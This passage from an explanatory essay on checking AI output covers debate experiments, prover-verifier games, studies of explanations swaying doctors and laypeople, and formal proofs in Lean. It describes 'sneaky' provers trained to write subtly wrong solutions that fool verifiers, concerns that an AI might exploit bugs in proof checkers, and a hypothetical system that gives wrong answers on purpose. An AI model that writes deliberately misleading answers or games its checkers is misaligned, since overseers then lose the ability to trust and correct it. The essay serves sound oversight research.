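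They also tested the effect of making advocates more persuasive. Each advocate wrote several versions of an argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. This selection made model judges less accurate when there was one advocate, as expected from the approval formula earlier, but more accurate when there were two, because persuasiveness helped the advocate for the correct answer more. The tests with people were more limited, but human judges were also less accurate when weaker models debated.

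Other experiments on debate have found no benefit. Khan and colleagues cite two 2022 experiments by Parrish and colleagues in which arguments written by people on both sides did not help judges answer hard reading questions. They also report that Michael and colleagues found no positive results in 2023 with language models as debaters. Si and colleagues' two-sided explanations, which had no rebuttals or verified quotations, did not improve discernment either.

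The debaters' skill may explain part of this difference. In two-thirds of the human judges' mistakes in Khan and colleagues' debates, the advocate for the right answer had chosen its quotations badly. The judges were also unusually well prepared. They were 21 of 30 recruits, selected for agreement with one another and the quality of their reasoning, and they had weeks of practice. They lacked only the story, which the debaters could quote. The experiment did not test whether debate helps judges who can't follow the reasoning.

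### Training a model to be checkable

Developers can train a model to write answers whose mistakes are easier to see, instead of giving the evaluator more help. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A large model, the *prover*, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*, scores how likely they are to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training took about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

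The prover plays two roles, depending on its instructions. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it should write wrong solutions that convince the verifier. Each round of training has two steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples that include the provers' output from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to get higher scores from the new verifier in both roles.

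V′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in that role. If V′ is above zero, the prover gains V′ for a solution that suits its role and loses V′ for one that does not. If V′ is zero or less, the prover loses 1 point. In the helpful role, the prover therefore loses points for a convincing mistake, whereas in ordinary RLHF it would gain points. This scoring is possible only because the developers already know the right answers.

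The sneaky solutions become more subtle as training goes on. In one problem, a girl is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, and the girl's father is five times as old as the girl. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows a first-round solution that multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. A third-round solution makes the girl five times as old as Aliya and correctly calculates from this that her father is 75. An evaluator who only checked the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. The verifier then trains on errors like this one, so the same trick is less likely to work in the next round.

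To test whether this helped, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected almost 16,000 judgements. About half of the solutions were right, so people could not do better just by accepting or rejecting more of them.

For comparison, the researchers trained another prover only to reach correct answers. It became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging those of less optimised models. With the helpful prover, people's accuracy rose from round to round and ended at about the level it had been before any of this training. The helpful prover gained about half as much accuracy as the one trained only for correctness, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility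 tax*.

So the method made the model more accurate without making its errors harder to catch, which training for correctness alone failed to do. It did not make errors easier to catch than they were at the start. The result of correctness-only training also shows that errors can become harder to detect when training doesn't reward persuasion, perhaps because a model that isn't rewarded for clarity stops being clear.

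The evidence about the sneaky prover is weaker. People seemed to get worse at judging its solutions over the rounds, which suggests that errors a small model misses are also hard for people to catch. But this result comes from an earlier pilot with only 10 people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected it. The same pilot included a prover trained only to get high scores from the verifier, regardless of correctness. People's accuracy did not change significantly over its rounds, even though the verifier had been trained on its mistakes.

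The method also depends on the size of the verifier. When it was ten times smaller, training became unstable, and when it was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool. The researchers used only one set of fairly easy problems with known answers. They hope a model trained this way would also write checkable answers in subjects where nobody knows the right answer, but they did not test this.

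*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes a way to avoid the loss of accuracy. Developers first train a *solver* only to be correct, then train a separate *translator* to rewrite its solutions in a form that the verifier can check. The paper proves that the game's equilibria are exactly the translators that are both faithful to the solver and checkable by the verifier. The proof doesn't show whether a hurried person would also find the translations easier to judge.

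### Evidence or caution

The methods differ most when the evaluator has little idea of the right answer. Cognitive forcing, reminders and coloured words all rely on her own judgement. That judgement was somewhat useful in the meal experiment, where people without AI found the right ingredient about half the time. It was much less useful in the bean experiment, where people's first estimates were off by 46% on average and none of the changes helped them tell good advice from bad.

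Debate helped people who knew very little. Without help, Khan and colleagues' judges were right only 60% of the time, not far above chance. Verified quotations gave them facts that neither advocate could alter. The coloured line in the maze experiments similarly gave people something to check, because anyone could see it cross a wall. Source documents can also provide facts to check against if an evaluator has time to read them. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found far more flaws in summaries when they had AI-written critiques, but that result alone does not show how often a critique turned people against a good summary.

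The methods that supply evidence are also harder to set up. Debate needed a program that could confirm quotations, and the prover-verifier method needed problems with known answers. A developer can add a reminder or a delay to any system, but people will probably then reject some right answers as well as wrong ones.

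## What the evidence implies for checking more capable systems

The argument that convincing errors will become a bigger problem as AI improves has three premises:

1. People judge an answer partly by the explanation that comes with it.
2. Training favours answers that people approve of.
3. As systems surpass the people who check them, those people become less able to tell whether an answer is right without relying on the explanation.

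If all three are true, people will accept a growing share of the mistakes that systems make. The number of accepted mistakes could still fall, because stronger systems may make far fewer mistakes overall.

### How well the evidence supports the premises

The experiments are good evidence that explanations sway people's judgement, at least for non-experts. One of the larger recent tests is a dermatology study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes how 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about 10 of them. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that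 can interpret images. The table shows how much their accuracy with AI differed from their accuracy without it, in percentage points.

| | Prediction and confidence | With written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 | +13.4 |
| AI wrong | −14.6 | −21.1 |

The extra loss when the AI was wrong was statistically significant (p = 0.035). But explanations raised overall accuracy, because the AI was usually right. On these figures, they would do so whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The trade-off was worse for the 111 novice medical students in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026). Misleading explanations lowered their diagnostic accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly raise it.

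The claim about training is true almost by definition wherever developers use human ratings. It is much less certain how much those ratings make errors more convincing. Wen and colleagues' experiment shows that this can happen when the reward model can't check the source, but the dispute over the experiment hasn't settled whether it also happens when the reward model can. Developers also train models on problems with known answers, which rewards accuracy directly. That doesn't guarantee that people can check the answers, since Kirchner and colleagues found that training for correctness alone made solutions harder to judge.

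The claim about independent checking has the least direct support. No experiment had the same experts check a system weaker than themselves and then a stronger one. The nearest substitute is to compare people with different amounts of knowledge. Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had the harder task of naming the skin condition. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Xu interprets this to mean that experts compare an explanation with what they already know, while people with less experience may treat it as another reason to believe the answer.

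If that is right, an expert checking a system that knows far more than she does is in much the same position as the layperson. This is an argument by analogy, and the physicians' resilience is a little uncertain. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct diagnoses that wrong advice could change. Still, medical students doing the same task deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did, which suggests that experience helps. The physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view, especially if it came with a written explanation. Zewe reports that they did best with the prediction alone.

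### Is checking easier than producing?

Some researchers think people will be able to check work they could not have produced. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gave "Evaluation is easier than generation" as one reason for hope in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Leike called it "a very general principle that holds across many domains", including alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Leike made the slightly narrower claim that this holds "for a lot of tasks that we care about".

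Leike acknowledges in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that the principle has exceptions. It is much easier to encrypt a message than to break the encryption, and easier to sign your name than to tell whether a scribble is your signature. Leike argues that the principle needs to hold only for the work people want from AI, and that it does hold for academic research. AI can also help with the checking. People overlook bugs in a large body of code, but they can more easily confirm a bug that someone has pointed out.

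Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, argues from experience that in virtually every field of research and development, checking work is far easier than producing it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, reads Christiano as thinking that checking solutions is generally "easy", which would make delegation "fundamentally viable in some deep, general sense". Someone who believed this could give AI very difficult work and keep whatever passed inspection.

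Wentworth thinks the intuition that checking an answer is easier than finding it comes from an unrepresentative class of problems. It is easier to check a password than to guess it, and easier to check a solution to an equation than to find one. Computer scientists call this class NP and define it, roughly, as the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Since problems must be easy to check to belong to the class, we can't infer from them that problems outside it are easy to check too. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. Wentworth expects people who delegate work to AI to get the properties they can easily check, and doubts that these include every property they need.

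One reply is that an evaluator doesn't have to be able to judge every possible answer. If a program is too tangled to follow, she can reject it and ask for a simpler one. This works as long as she notices that she can't follow it. Training on approval makes her less likely to notice, because it favours wrong answers that show no sign of trouble. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the evaluator who cited invented statistics thought she had checked the argument and was not confused by it.

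Christiano's examples from research and Wentworth's doubts can both be right, because most everyday experience of checking comes from work that nobody optimised against the checker. How much of the checker's advantage would survive such optimisation depends on what else she can consult. In his essay, Leike leaves open how much easier evaluation is than generation without feedback from the real world, such as whether judging code is still easier than writing it if the evaluator isn't allowed to run it.

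### Checks that bypass the explanation

Formal proof comes closest to a check that persuasion cannot affect. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing formal proofs.

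The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, and nobody had to read the argument or find it persuasive. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written programs had checked the result. Two of these programs have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof. The checks ran on an exported copy of the proof that no malicious code in the original could reach.

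People still had to check that the computer had proved the right statement. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had examined it, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how a formal statement can be wrong. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean also allows zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

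People would notice that slip, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is harder to catch. OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume so. Some statements are also very long. A formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

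The checking programs can have bugs too. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) said he had not yet seen an AI do this without being asked to. Breitner wrote one of the two checkers that come with a proof of their own reliability.

Progress in AI has also made this kind of check much faster. Hales recounts that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 years of work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Independent checking therefore doesn't have to weaken as systems improve, at least for claims that people can state precisely enough for a computer to check.

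Software tests also let people check a program without relying on the AI's explanation, but only for the cases someone tries. If a program fails on a fraction q of possible inputs, the chance that it passes n randomly chosen tests is (1 − q)ⁿ. A program that fails on 1% of inputs will pass 100 such tests about 37% of the time. A faulty program is more likely to pass if the model that wrote it was rewarded in training for passing the tests people tend to choose, as with the faulty programs that passed evaluators' tests in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Tests are also weak evidence of security, because an attacker looks for the input that nobody tried.

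When an answer rests on published sources, the evaluator can check part of it without relying on the AI's explanation. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) divides this work into three steps. The doctor checks whether the cited studies exist and contain what the AI attributes to them, then whether the AI has interpreted them correctly, and finally whether its conclusion follows from them and suits the patient. The first step is straightforward, but by the third the doctor may have to reconstruct the whole argument, which removes most of the reason for using the AI.

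Judgements about research directions or public policy usually have the least independent evidence to check them against. The outcome may take years to appear, and even then nobody can see what would have happened under another choice. In Herdağdelen and colleagues' study, the specialists who adopted an AI agent's randomly chosen methods had expertise and the data, but no result to compare their choice with. Difficulty also varies within research, and *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* starts from the observation that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others.

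| Check | What the evaluator can rely on instead of the explanation | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A computer's check of every step | The formal statement may not say what people meant |
| Software tests | The program's behaviour on the inputs tried | Failures on other inputs |
| Cited sources | The text of each source | Wrong interpretation or a wrong overall conclusion |
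| Research or policy judgement | Her own knowledge and partial evidence | The argument may be wrong in ways that nothing available reveals |

Debate and prover-verifier games are meant to extend reliable checking to answers in the lower half of this table, but their successes so far have depended on verified quotations or known answers. The three-premise argument is therefore weak for mathematics that people can formalise and much stronger for advice about what to research or which policy to adopt. Whether Leike's hopes for alignment research are realistic depends on how much of that research resembles the upper half.

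### Experts and newer models

Most participants in the experiments were non-experts who had a few minutes for each answer, and most of the models are now out of date. Experts with more time should catch more errors, but newer models probably make fewer of the obvious mistakes that helped people notice when older models were wrong.

Recent studies of clinicians suggest that training and professional duty are not enough to ensure that people catch an AI's errors. In a trial published in April 2026, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictional cases and could consult GPT-4o. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* explains that the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions one group received. About 70% of participants consulted the AI. Ashoo reports that the group with flawed advice scored 14 points lower, although the physicians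 could also use standard medical resources.

In a second study that Ashoo describes, junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o, and they did no better when the stakes were higher. Neither study separates the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer. Both used GPT-4o, which is far behind the best models of late 2026, and researchers wrote the errors in the first. The studies are stronger evidence that professionals miss errors than that more capable models make errors harder to find.

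*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and non-expert participants. The researchers recruited 416 people online to answer 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. They chose questions that were hard for models. At least three people answered each question, and the researchers used the most common answer. Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, answered 65.3% of the questions correctly, and people working alone answered 62.5% correctly.

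People and Sonnet often failed on different questions. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all questions, so people had a good deal to contribute, but they contributed less when an AI helped them. In one condition, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. In another, Google's Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in many of the answers. The table compares accuracy with and without this help, split by whether the model was right when it answered alone.

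| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| All questions, help from Sonnet | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| All questions, help from Gemini | 62.5% | 64.5% |

People answered more questions correctly when the models were right, and this gain hid most of the damage on questions the models got wrong. Offering alternative answers did not solve the problem either. On two sets of questions, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% and 16% of the time.

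Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions don't establish that the help caused the difference. The rationales and filled-in answers also arrived together with the AI's suggestions, so their separate effects are unknown. Still, the pattern matches the results of the older experiments with much weaker models. We still lack a study in which experts with ample time check the strongest current models on problems near the limit of their own ability.

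### When errors become rare

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 20% of them wrong, and an evaluator accepts 40% of the wrong ones. A stronger system is wrong only 2% of the time, but its errors are so convincing that she accepts 90% of them. In both cases she rejects 5% of the right answers.

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80 | 18 |
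| Wrong answers caught | 120 | 2 |
| Right answers rejected | 40 | 49 |

The stronger system is clearly better if all errors are equally harmful, since 18 get through instead of 80. But almost all of the improvement comes from the system, and the human check now contributes very little. With the weaker system, the evaluator catches three errors for every right answer she rejects, whereas with the stronger one she rejects about 24 right answers for every error she catches.

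Total harm could still rise. If people trust the stronger system with more important decisions, and each of its 18 accepted errors is about 4.5 times as harmful, those errors will do more damage than the weaker system's 80. If people ask it ten times as many questions, they will accept 180 errors. If the system gave wrong answers on purpose, those errors could fall on important questions, and human checkers would catch only a tenth of them.

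The 90% in this example is an assumption, but there is a reason to expect high figures when errors are rare, even if explanations become no more persuasive. An evaluator who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should accept answers more readily as the system improves. In the signal-detection model, where p is the share of right answers, her best threshold is

c = −ln[p / (1 − p)] / d′

Before she saw explanations, the hypothetical evaluator had a d′ of 1.29. At that level of ability, if 80% of answers are right, her best threshold accepts 67% of the wrong ones. If 98% are right, her best threshold accepts 99% of the wrong ones, even though she is just as able and careful as before. To stay as strict with the better system as with the weaker one, she would have to treat a missed error as about 12 times as bad as a wrongful rejection.

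Real people may also become less attentive as wrong answers become rarer. Psychologists have found that people searching images for a target, such as a weapon in X-rayed luggage, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The experiments on AI explanations can't show whether people also miss a larger share of wrong answers when those are rare, because in most of the experiments the AI was wrong at least 16% of the time. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports interviews with people about when they stop checking an AI assistant's work, but interviews can't measure how many errors people miss.

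Jones and colleagues' experiment hints that a more capable system's record could make evaluators more willing to defer to it. Students who got feedback were much more likely to give up a confident right answer if the AI's four previous answers had all been right, which was a sensible response to that record. A system that is right 98% of the time would usually have a much longer run of right answers. An evaluator who looked at 20 of its answers would have a 67% chance of seeing no errors.

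Rare errors are also hard to study. At an error rate of 2%, researchers would need about 5,000 answers to observe 100 errors, and they would have to know whether each answer was correct. They could instead plant known errors among the real answers to test whether people were still paying attention. But researchers can only plant errors they know how to make, and these might be easier to catch than the errors a stronger system makes by itself.
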